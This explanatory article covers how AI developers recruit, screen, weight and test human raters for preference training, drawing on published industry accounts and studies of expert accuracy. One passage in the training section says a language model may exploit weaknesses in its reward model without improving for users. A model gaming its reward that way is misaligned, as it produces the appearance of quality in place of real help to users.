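# How to choose which humans supply feedback for training AI systems

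## What raters do and what a good label is

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on human judgements of what the systems produce. For example, a chatbot gives two answers to one question, a person reads both and records which is better, and the company uses many thousands of these records to change how the chatbot answers later. That person is a *rater* (also called a labeler, annotator or judge), and each recorded judgement is a *label*. The company has to decide whose labels to collect. It could hire people with the right degrees, keep the people whose labels match everyone else's, or keep the people who do well on questions it already has answers to. These policies can easily select different people, and it isn't obvious which gives the best labels on questions nobody at the company can answer.

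Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature. One of them, a former journalist who went by the name Katya, spent her first project writing questions that a user might ask, ideal answers to them, and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. On her next project she graded conversations between a chatbot and real users on whether the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Models can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can test whether a program runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, which creates the demand for human raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human preferences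 also remain central to safety training.

### From a label to a trained model

The standard way to use labels is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using Atari games and simulated robots. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network learned from these choices to predict which clip a person would prefer, and the robot or game player then trained on those predictions instead of directly on human feedback. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a ready scoring formula.

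*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt; ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs raters would prefer. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Raters preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

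Raters compare answers because comparing is often much easier than writing a perfect one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the second, longer answer. The label records only that preference, so it gives the reward model no direct information about whether the rater chose the answer for the correct name, the advice or the length.

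The reward model gives each answer a single number, its score. To turn scores into predictions about raters, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then:

P(rater prefers A) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

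To train the reward model, the developer uses the formula to find the scores that make the raters' labels most probable. If three raters in four prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, whatever the raters' reasons. If they preferred A because it reads more smoothly, even though only B is correct, the reward model will still score A 1.1 higher, and the language model will learn to write more answers like it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in such data, along with a preference for long answers and standards that drift over time.

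Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. This accounts for random slips, which fall on both sides and, given enough labels, don't change the order of the answers. A *shared error*, a mistake that many raters make on the same item, can reverse the order, and more labels from the same sort of people only make the reversed order look better supported. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were labelled by only one contractor because of cost.

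Raters can also disagree without any of them being wrong. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling their comparisons then produces a score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how it combined their labels, rather than a neutral "human preference".

In the last step of training, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting better for its users. The penalty limits the damage from bad labels but doesn't correct them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups these methods with RLHF as preference fine-tuning. The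 choice of raters matters to them for the same reason.

### Choosing people, weighting them and training them

Choosing raters *by traits* means using facts about a person, such as a medical degree or ten years in a law firm. Such a fact is a *proxy trait*, a stand-in for the quality of the person's labels, and the developer can look it up before the person has labelled anything. Choosing *by agreement* means having several raters label the same items and keeping those who tend to match the rest. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers for this. Choosing *by performance* means mixing in *known-answer questions*, whose answers the developer already has or will learn later, and keeping the people who get them right. Only this last method measures accuracy directly, but it does so on questions the developer doesn't need raters to label.

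A developer can use the same information to *weight* raters instead of selecting them, counting some people's labels more than others'. If a rater with a weight of 3 calls an answer harmful and two raters with a weight of 1 each call it harmless, the verdict is harmful, by 3 to 2. Selection is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists whether weighting by confidence improves a trained model as an open problem. A developer might give less weight to individual labels that a rater felt unsure of, or to all labels from raters whose confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right.

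Training changes how a given person labels, though from the outside the result can look like good selection. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 people at random into three groups and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the group that gave personal opinions, average agreement was 73.9%, with a kappa of 0.20. (Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) In the group that worked from detailed guidelines, agreement was 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group, which had only a short definition of hate speech, did no better than the first, with 72.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.15. Because the groups were random, the higher agreement came from the detailed guidelines rather than from who the raters were.

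The guidelines led raters to apply one definition of hate speech consistently. Whether that definition is the right one is a separate question, which depends on what the labels are for.

### What a label can be good at

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers have given raters three different jobs, generally without saying which. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply *evidence* about something the designers don't know. Or they may have the *authority*, as representatives of a wider population, to decide how the system should behave.

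A user with a bad back asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is safe, and the chatbot names a dose but doesn't warn about alcohol. A rater has to mark the answer as harmful or not.

If the job is extension, the right label is whatever the designers would have chosen. For example, if company policy allows any dosage answer that stays within the limits on the packet, the right label for such an answer is "not harmful", even if the rater disagrees. The best raters reliably reproduce the designers' decisions, and they need no medical knowledge beyond what the policy calls for. The designers can easily check raters' work by labelling some of the same answers themselves and comparing. When a rater's label differs from theirs, they can overrule it, because their decision is the only standard for a correct label. InstructGPT worked largely this way. Ouyang and colleagues write that they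 were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

Labels can also serve as evidence about a fact, such as whether that dose, taken with a few drinks, would injure someone. The answer doesn't depend on company policy, so a pharmacist is now a better rater than someone who has memorized the policy, and designers who ignore the pharmacist are discarding information they paid for. On Coyne's account, agreement between raters is useful here because raters who agree may have the fact right. They may also share an error. Known-answer questions can also be used to test raters, if the answers come from pharmacology. If the designers based the answer key on their own opinions, the test measures extension, even when every question is about drugs.

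Evidence can also be about what a community believes. A pharmacist has no special advantage in judging whether most people would object to the chatbot's answer, because that is a fact about other people's opinions. The developer needs a cross-section of the community, or someone who knows its views unusually well. If 60% object, the developer should record 60%, because a single label of "harmful" discards what the developer set out to measure. Removing the raters who disagree with the majority would falsify the result. Röttger and colleagues make a similar point about projects that ask for personal views. In those projects, agreement between raters can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the raters are working, so a larger survey would be a better check.

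When raters act as an authority, they decide whether the system should be able to give such answers at all. Their decision gives the designers a reason to comply even if the designers think it mistaken, much as a vote would. Coyne sets two conditions: the raters must be a random or representative draw from the population, and the designers must have consented to the arrangement. A test of accuracy doesn't apply, since the raters are not reporting on anything. An outsider can instead check whether the draw was fair and whether the designers left the result unchanged.

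Some of these jobs conflict. Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension flatly inconsistent, which seems right, because a company cannot defer to the public while dismissing members of the public who disagree with it. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want only the truth about the dose, in which case they should hire people who know about doses. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury. People may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because of how the court picked the jurors.

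Instructions often don't tell raters what kind of judgment to make. OpenAI told its contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a contractor could read "harmless" as a matter of company policy, medical fact or public opinion. Coyne suggests that this kind of confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first had contractors judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

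Coyne goes further in the same direction and proposes splitting a quality such as harmlessness into its parts, and recruiting, instructing and checking raters separately for each. This doesn't settle how much each part should count when they conflict. Coyne concedes this, but replies that a single combined label already contains a hidden weighting of the parts.

### Testing a filter without the answers

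Once a developer has decided that it wants evidence about facts from its raters, it still has to find out whether its way of choosing them works. A filter, which is a rule for keeping some raters and dropping others, would be most useful for *target questions*, where the developer wants labels but has no answers to check them against. But testing the filter on these questions requires comparing the labels that get through it with the right answers, and a developer that had those answers would hardly need the raters.

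Ghafouri and colleagues studied inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Some raters contradicted themselves badly. One gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent half of the raters had scored prompts about 13 points lower on average, so removing inconsistent raters made the pool stricter.

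PluriHarms has no answer key, so it can't show whether filtering out inconsistent raters made the pool more accurate. A person who gives two opposite answers to one question must be wrong once, but consistent ratings can also be inaccurate, since a rater who gives 100 to everything never contradicts himself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model. Hiring by background would not have prevented the inconsistency, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of it.

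The difficulty grows as models improve. AISI's standard case, which builds on questions Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell raised in 2019, is a model that knows more about the task than its raters do. The quality of the model's output is knowable in theory, but the raters may be unable to judge it at the time, as when they read code and cannot tell whether it will run. Work on *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, starts from the same situation.

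Researchers can still study the question indirectly. They can hide known answers and see which filter would have found the people who knew them. They can ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, or pay for a slow, careful verdict on a small sample and treat it as the truth. These tests all use questions that somebody can eventually answer, so the developer has to assume that people who did well on them would also do well on the target questions.

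## How AI developers have recruited and screened raters

In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published a fairly detailed account of how they found raters for their early chatbots. Developers have since turned to hiring professionals through specialist firms, and they publish much less about whom they choose and why. Most of what outsiders know about screening therefore comes from procedures that are three or four years old.

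### Screening for the early chatbots

OpenAI found the contractors for InstructGPT on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Some of the prompts would touch on sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice harmful outputs and who were alert to the preferences of different groups. They screened candidates on four criteria:

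1. **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked which prompts and outputs could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers had marked the same texts themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
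3. **Writing answers.** Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for a careful reply. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. **Self-assessment.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many groups between them, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria.

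The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The fourth criterion has no right answer, so the researchers used their judgement to choose about 40 people from anonymized results.

The first two criteria measure candidates' agreement with the researchers, not with each other. They work as known-answer questions, with the researchers' own opinions as the answer key. Coyne takes this as a sign that raters are there to extend the designers' judgement. The writing test also measures performance, as judged by the researchers. Only the self-assessment uses a trait, and OpenAI had to rely on candidates' own reports of it.

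With its 75% cut-off, OpenAI asked candidates to agree with its researchers about as often as researchers had agreed with one another on a similar task. In that earlier project, on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, the researchers agreed about 73% of the time.

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who produced no training data and didn't take the screening test. These raters agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group. These results don't show that screening made raters more consistent with each other. However, OpenAI designed the screen to find people who agreed with its researchers, and neither figure measures agreement with the researchers.

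Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of raters whose labels it wasn't trained on. They split their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters it was trained on. The small drop suggests that replacing some of OpenAI's raters with similar people would have changed little. It is weaker evidence about people from other backgrounds, since about three quarters of the 19 raters who answered a survey were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

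OpenAI screened raters for sensitivity to harm, but told them to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

Meta's screening was longer and had firmer pass marks. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, candidates took four tests. The first lasted 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two parts. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them. To pass, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already judged, and had to match the team on at least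 27 (87%). In the fourth, they wrote replies to at least six of 18 prompts. Staff assessed whether the replies were ready to use, and candidates needed an average score above 4.

All four tests selected people by performance, and except on the grammar and reading questions, the answer key was again the developer's own view. The pass mark of 87% is well above the 73% agreement among researchers on the summaries project, which suggests that Meta's questions were more clear-cut than the comparisons raters usually face. Meta also had content managers review written answers and approve, edit or reject them. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI developers have published about their training methods, points out that the four tests may have applied only to the people who wrote answers. Other people may have made the roughly 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected. Meta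 didn't disclose how many raters it used or who they were.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited raters mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and partly on Upwork. On Mechanical Turk, it invited US workers who held the site's "master" qualification. It had also tried the general and international pools, where the work looked considerably worse on spot-checks, though it made no systematic comparison. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, but chose not to test any rater's labels.

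Anthropic selected some workers by how well they wrote and conversed, partly because writing is easier to assess than labels. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations probably also have better judgement about answers. The selected workers were not much more educated than the general workers: 20 of 28 (71%) had at least a college degree, compared with 74 of 115 (64%). Anthropic hoped that varied data from a lightly vetted crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking.

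When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Choosing at random between two answers would give 50% agreement, so the kappa was roughly 0.26. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Low agreement is also weaker evidence of poor labelling here than it would have been at OpenAI, because Anthropic had largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

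Anthropic's instructions warned workers to be very careful not to reward false statements, but the researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In one test, the reward models scored a confident but inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both answers themselves, and the unfamiliar style may explain the failure just as well as faulty labels would.

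Anthropic did filter the labels by raters' confidence. Workers recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, and the company threw out every comparison marked with the weakest preference.

None of the three companies reported dropping raters for disagreeing with other raters, but one research project did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested whether arguments between AI models help people find the right answer. The researchers used the workers' labels to evaluate the models, not to train them. Pareto, a data firm, helped to vet the workers, who then practised for a week on 24 questions and saw the correct answer after each one. After a further week, the researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus, along with anyone whose explanations had earned a low rating. The researchers knew the correct answers, and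 found that ranking the workers by accuracy gave nearly the same order.

*BeaverTails* (2023) describes a public dataset for safety training. A contractor supplied 70 full-time workers with experience of commercial labelling, and the researchers wanted at least 90% agreement in the batches they inspected. Agreement began at 60–70% and took two months to reach 88–92%. The researchers blamed the early disagreements on overly simple criteria for what counts as harmful. For part of the two months, they and the contractor discussed workers' questions almost daily, so the improvement probably came more from clearer instructions than from better workers.

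### Hiring professionals through specialist firms

These early projects mostly used careful generalists. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on their ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars to professionals who can write down what makes work in their field good. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

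Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment site that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes that AI labs and other businesses draw on the same network of experts. Mercor says the network has more than five million people, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If about 30,000 of them work in a given week, that is fewer than one in a hundred, so Mercor's selection methods strongly affect who produces the data.

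Katya, a former journalist who worked on two Mercor projects, described the process to 凤凰网. An AI called Melvin interviewed her on camera, with specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later she was offered work by email, on condition that she sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. The interview covered her history, so she was selected by traits, and she mentions no trial task with known answers. Other workers later reviewed what her project had produced. Her second job began even faster, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. This is one worker's experience, and Mercor may well test people more rigorously for other projects.

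Her managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". If raters were meant to reproduce that company's judgement, they had only the written instructions to work from.

Firms like Mercor and Scale AI advertise the impressive careers of their experts, but the people they call experts are in very different situations. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals coping with layoffs, underemployed writers, people who do the work alongside a full-time job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find full-time work. A developer that asks for financial analysts might therefore get current analysts, former analysts, or people who have only studied finance.

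Developers still run more elaborate screens for some projects. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected ratings of whether chatbot answers in 47 language varieties read as if a native speaker had written them. Meta recruited native speakers from the region where each variety is spoken, then used screening tests to remove unreliable raters. It trained one or two experts per language to give the other raters feedback and to label some of the answers as a reference. At least three people rated each pair of answers using detailed written criteria. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

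Meta set aside 1,766 of the 6,423 labeled pairs to test how well AI models could do the raters' job, and used most of the rest to train AI judges. It then used feedback from one of these judges to train a small language model. Human raters found that the model had improved, but AI evaluators put the gain 0.6 points higher.

It is hard to tell how much feedback still comes directly from people. Chalkidis finds that developers increasingly rely on data that AI models produce. In Anthropic's influential Constitutional AI technique, developers write principles and a model generates training data that follows them. Meta said of Llama 3 in 2024 that "most of our training data is model-generated". People may still have done most of the judging, since they can compare answers that a model wrote. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 describe workers on outside platforms who choose between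 outputs for training, grade outputs against criteria and probe for safety weaknesses. People were therefore still supplying comparisons in 2025, though Anthropic didn't say how many.

Mercor's growth since then shows that demand for human work continues. But some of that work is now writing the criteria for a good answer, as on Katya's first project, and a developer can apply one expert's criteria to many answers. A mistake in those criteria could therefore affect far more training data than a single wrong label would.

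### How much developers leave out

Chalkidis put ten questions to the public documents for six families of models from five companies. One of the questions was how the developer hires, selects and prepares its raters. The survey runs up to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and found the following answers:

| Model family | Fullest account of hiring raters | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
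| GPT (OpenAI) | InstructGPT, 2022: vendors, screening test, demographics | Nothing from GPT-4 onwards |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2022 paper: platforms, light vetting, demographics | Claude 3 and 4: outside platforms engage and manage the workers |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 2, 2023: four tests | Nothing on selection; Llama 4 mentions data from vendors |
| Gemini (Google) | Gemini 1: some projects consider diversity of gender, age and ethnicity | Nothing further |
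| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

Chalkidis also graded the answers to all ten questions from 0, for no information, to 4, for information that meets the standards of open science. Only the developers of GPT, Claude and Llama provided high-quality information, and only for their early models. The industry as a whole may disclose less than these grades suggest, because Chalkidis excluded the French company Mistral on the grounds that its documents contain nothing meaningful about the subject.

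In the survey, Chalkidis gives most weight to three explanations: developers now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and they use more feedback from AI models. He doesn't rule out trade secrecy. The second explanation seems doubtful for the choice of raters, because going from 40 freelancers with a screening test to a network of millions of professionals is a large change, and developers have published almost nothing about how they adapted their checks to it.

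Academic researchers publish more, but they also leave gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 language technology papers from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 labelling tasks. These are research datasets and evaluations, so the results don't show what AI companies do with their training data. The study used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check every paper for 26 details that a paper might report. On a sample that people also checked, the model's agreement with the final human verdict was 0.606 on Krippendorff's alpha. The trained human readers often disagreed about what a paper had disclosed, and their agreement with each other was 0.585.

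The team started with 61 papers for that sample and dropped 20. In some, the readers couldn't determine how many labelling tasks there were, even after rereading. Others described more tasks than the readers could reliably tell apart.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers often report how they recruited raters, the raters' expertise and how much they labelled. Papers often omit whether the raters were trained, how well they knew the language, what they earned, how the researchers settled disagreements and how closely the raters agreed. Reporting has improved since 2018, but these omissions remain especially common in papers that use people to evaluate AI models. The omissions make it harder to learn which raters to hire. For example, if a paper reports good labels from experts but doesn't mention training, readers can't tell how much the raters' expertise contributed to the quality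 of the labels.

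## Choosing raters by credentials, experience and other traits

A developer can check a medical degree in minutes. Testing an applicant's labels takes longer, because someone has to write questions, find the answers and pay people to take the test. The developer can't run such a test on target questions, so a degree may be one of the few things it can judge applicants by.

Checking credentials costs little, but hiring people who have them is expensive. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) used specialists in seven fields, hired on Upwork, to choose between pairs of long answers. Each choice took 15 to 30 minutes and cost $3.25, or $845 for 260 judgements. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid four people with PhDs and one with a master's degree an average of $31 an hour to rank AI-written research reports.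 Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, or about $25 of a rater's time. The developer pays extra for every label, so it needs some reason to think the credentials improve the labels.

These traits are mostly found on a CV or platform profile: degrees, job titles, years of experience, publications, and ratings from past clients. Different issues arise with intelligence tests, which researchers have tried on forecasters, and with demographic traits, which matter when raters speak for a population.

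### Why a good trait stops working once everyone has it

A trait is useful for choosing raters only if applicants who have it give better labels than applicants who don't. A correlation between the trait and good labels in the general population is not enough.

Suppose that each year of medical training adds 2 percentage points to a person's accuracy on medical questions. People with the same training still differ from one another, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 6 points. A developer advertises to the general public and gets applicants ranging from complete beginners to senior doctors, so that the standard deviation of their training is 4 years. Differences in training then produce differences in accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 × 4 = 8 points. The correlation between training and accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and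 1 a perfect one, is:

r = 8 / √(8² + 6²) = 0.8

Now the developer considers only applicants with a medical degree. Their training varies much less, with a standard deviation of 1 year, and contributes only 2 points:

r = 2 / √(2² + 6²) ≈ 0.32

Each year of training adds 2 points to accuracy in both pools, but training accounts for 64% of the variation in accuracy among the public and only 10% among the doctors. This is because the doctors differ less in how much training they have, which statisticians call *restriction of range*. Picking the longest-trained doctor gains the developer little, because most of the differences in accuracy among doctors come from things that aren't on a CV, such as how carefully someone reads.

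If a study finds that seniority doesn't predict accuracy among professors, members of the public may still do worse than professors. A developer deciding which doctor to hire likewise needs more evidence than a study showing that doctors do much better than the public.

### Whether scientists know who the best experts are

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether scientists with higher standing were more accurate about facts in their own fields. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for people working in medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, ecology and conservation. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, 123 in all, ranging from relative novices to people with up to 50 years of experience.

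Participants first introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 ("no expertise") to 10 ("highly expert"), based on how well they expected each person to do on the test. A person's status was the average score they received from the others.

The test had five to ten questions about quantities, whose answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. Most then discussed their answers with the group, and everyone answered again in private. Burgman and colleagues measured how far the best guesses were from the true values, on a scale that kept one wild guess from dominating a person's result.

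The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the six workshops. In the last two rows, a positive number means people with higher status were more accurate.

| Correlation of status with | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Number of publications | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| Qualifications | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| The person's score for themselves | 0.68 | 0.94 |
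| Accuracy before discussion | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy after discussion | −0.12 | 0.47 |

People largely agreed on who the experts were, even in workshops where most had just met, and they gave the most weight to experience. But none of the 12 correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to performance, and that the only way to find accurate people is to test them.

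The data support a slightly weaker conclusion. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so these workshops could easily have missed a moderately useful trait. Nine of the 12 correlations favour people with higher status, and the average is about 0.19. Status probably helped a little, though a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Burgman and colleagues also compared accuracy only with status, not directly with experience, publications or degrees, any of which could have predicted accuracy better or worse than status did.

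Two of the workshops had a restricted range of qualifications. Everyone there had a relevant postgraduate qualification, and the correlation between qualifications and status fell to 0.06 and 0.02. The participants couldn't use degrees to tell each other apart, and a developer whose applicants all have doctorates can't use degrees to tell them apart either.

The group's average answer was generally at least as accurate as the most respected person's, and often much more accurate. In one workshop, the most respected person was the second most accurate and slightly beat the average. However, Burgman and colleagues compared the most respected person's answers before discussion with the group's answers after it. Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops, so some of the group's advantage came from talking rather than averaging.

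### Who can predict the results of an experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope had a larger sample and could look at each kind of expertise separately. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 incentives. Some earned money for each 100 points, for example, while others earned money for charity. DellaVigna and Pope then told 208 academics the average score under three of the incentives and asked them to predict the average under the other 15. The academics were economists and psychologists, most of them from a list of participants in behavioural economics conferences.

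DellaVigna and Pope compared three kinds of expertise:

- **Standing in the profession.** Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. The least-cited third of the academics was the most accurate third, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics.
- **Knowledge of the subject.** Behavioural economists did no better than other economists. Academics who had written a paper on the topic behind an incentive, such as charitable giving, were no better at predicting its effect. The data rule out an improvement of more than about 8 points, when the average error was 169.
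- **Knowledge of the setting.** Half of the academics had run studies with workers from the same website, Amazon Mechanical Turk. They were no more accurate than the other half.

The academics had expected otherwise. On average, they thought the 15 most-cited people among them would do better than the rest.

Averaging forecasts improved accuracy far more than any credential did. A single academic missed by 169 points on average, about 8% of the typical score. The average of five academics' forecasts missed by 114 points, and the average of 20 missed by 99. The average of all 208 missed by 93 and was more accurate than 96% of the individuals. Most of the gain came from the first few people, because averaging cancels only the mistakes that differ between forecasters. The errors that remain with 208 forecasters are largely shared, so another 200 similar academics would hardly reduce them.

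DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from undergraduates, MBA students and 762 online workers. In one comparison, the online workers' forecasts were off by 272 points on average and the academics' by 175. Among the academics, however, the more senior ones didn't make smaller errors. Restriction of range can explain part of this pattern, but not why the most-cited academics did slightly worse.

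The academics' advantage disappeared when the task was to rank the incentives by effectiveness. In every group, the typical person's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, and the academics' had 0.83. Online workers tended to guess too low for every incentive, which made their errors large but left the order intact. Raters who compare two chatbot answers are also ranking, so this may be the more relevant result for AI feedback, but predicting how fast people press keys is very different from judging whether a legal argument is sound.

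Forecasters' accuracy on one easy question predicted their accuracy on the others better than any credential did. The question was about a payment of 4 cents per 100 points, one of the 15 incentives. Forecasters had just seen the scores for payments of 1 cent and 10 cents, so a little reasoning was enough to get close to the right answer. Academics who were 100 points closer on this question were about 9 points closer on the others. The same difference went with a 24-point improvement for students and 31 points for online workers. Among academics, accuracy on this question was the only factor that consistently predicted accuracy on the others, in an analysis that also included rank, citations, field, time spent and confidence.

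DellaVigna and Pope then combined this question with time spent and confidence to pick the most promising fifth of the online workers. They tested the selection rule on people whose results they hadn't used to develop it. The average forecast of the chosen workers missed by 73 points, compared with 95 for the academics. Workers selected without the easy question did less well. When DellaVigna and Pope applied the same approach to the academics and included their credentials, the chosen fifth was no better than the rest. A test, like a degree, can only sort people who differ, and the academics differed less in skill than the online workers did.

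### Experts and crowd workers as raters of AI

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, lets researchers compare feedback from experts and ordinary crowd workers. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that two experts and two crowd workers labelled each comparison, and that an expert was someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the comparisons.

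Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed experts and crowd workers separately. The two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so a graduate degree didn't make raters interchangeable. On 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these, counting ties as a label, and the groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

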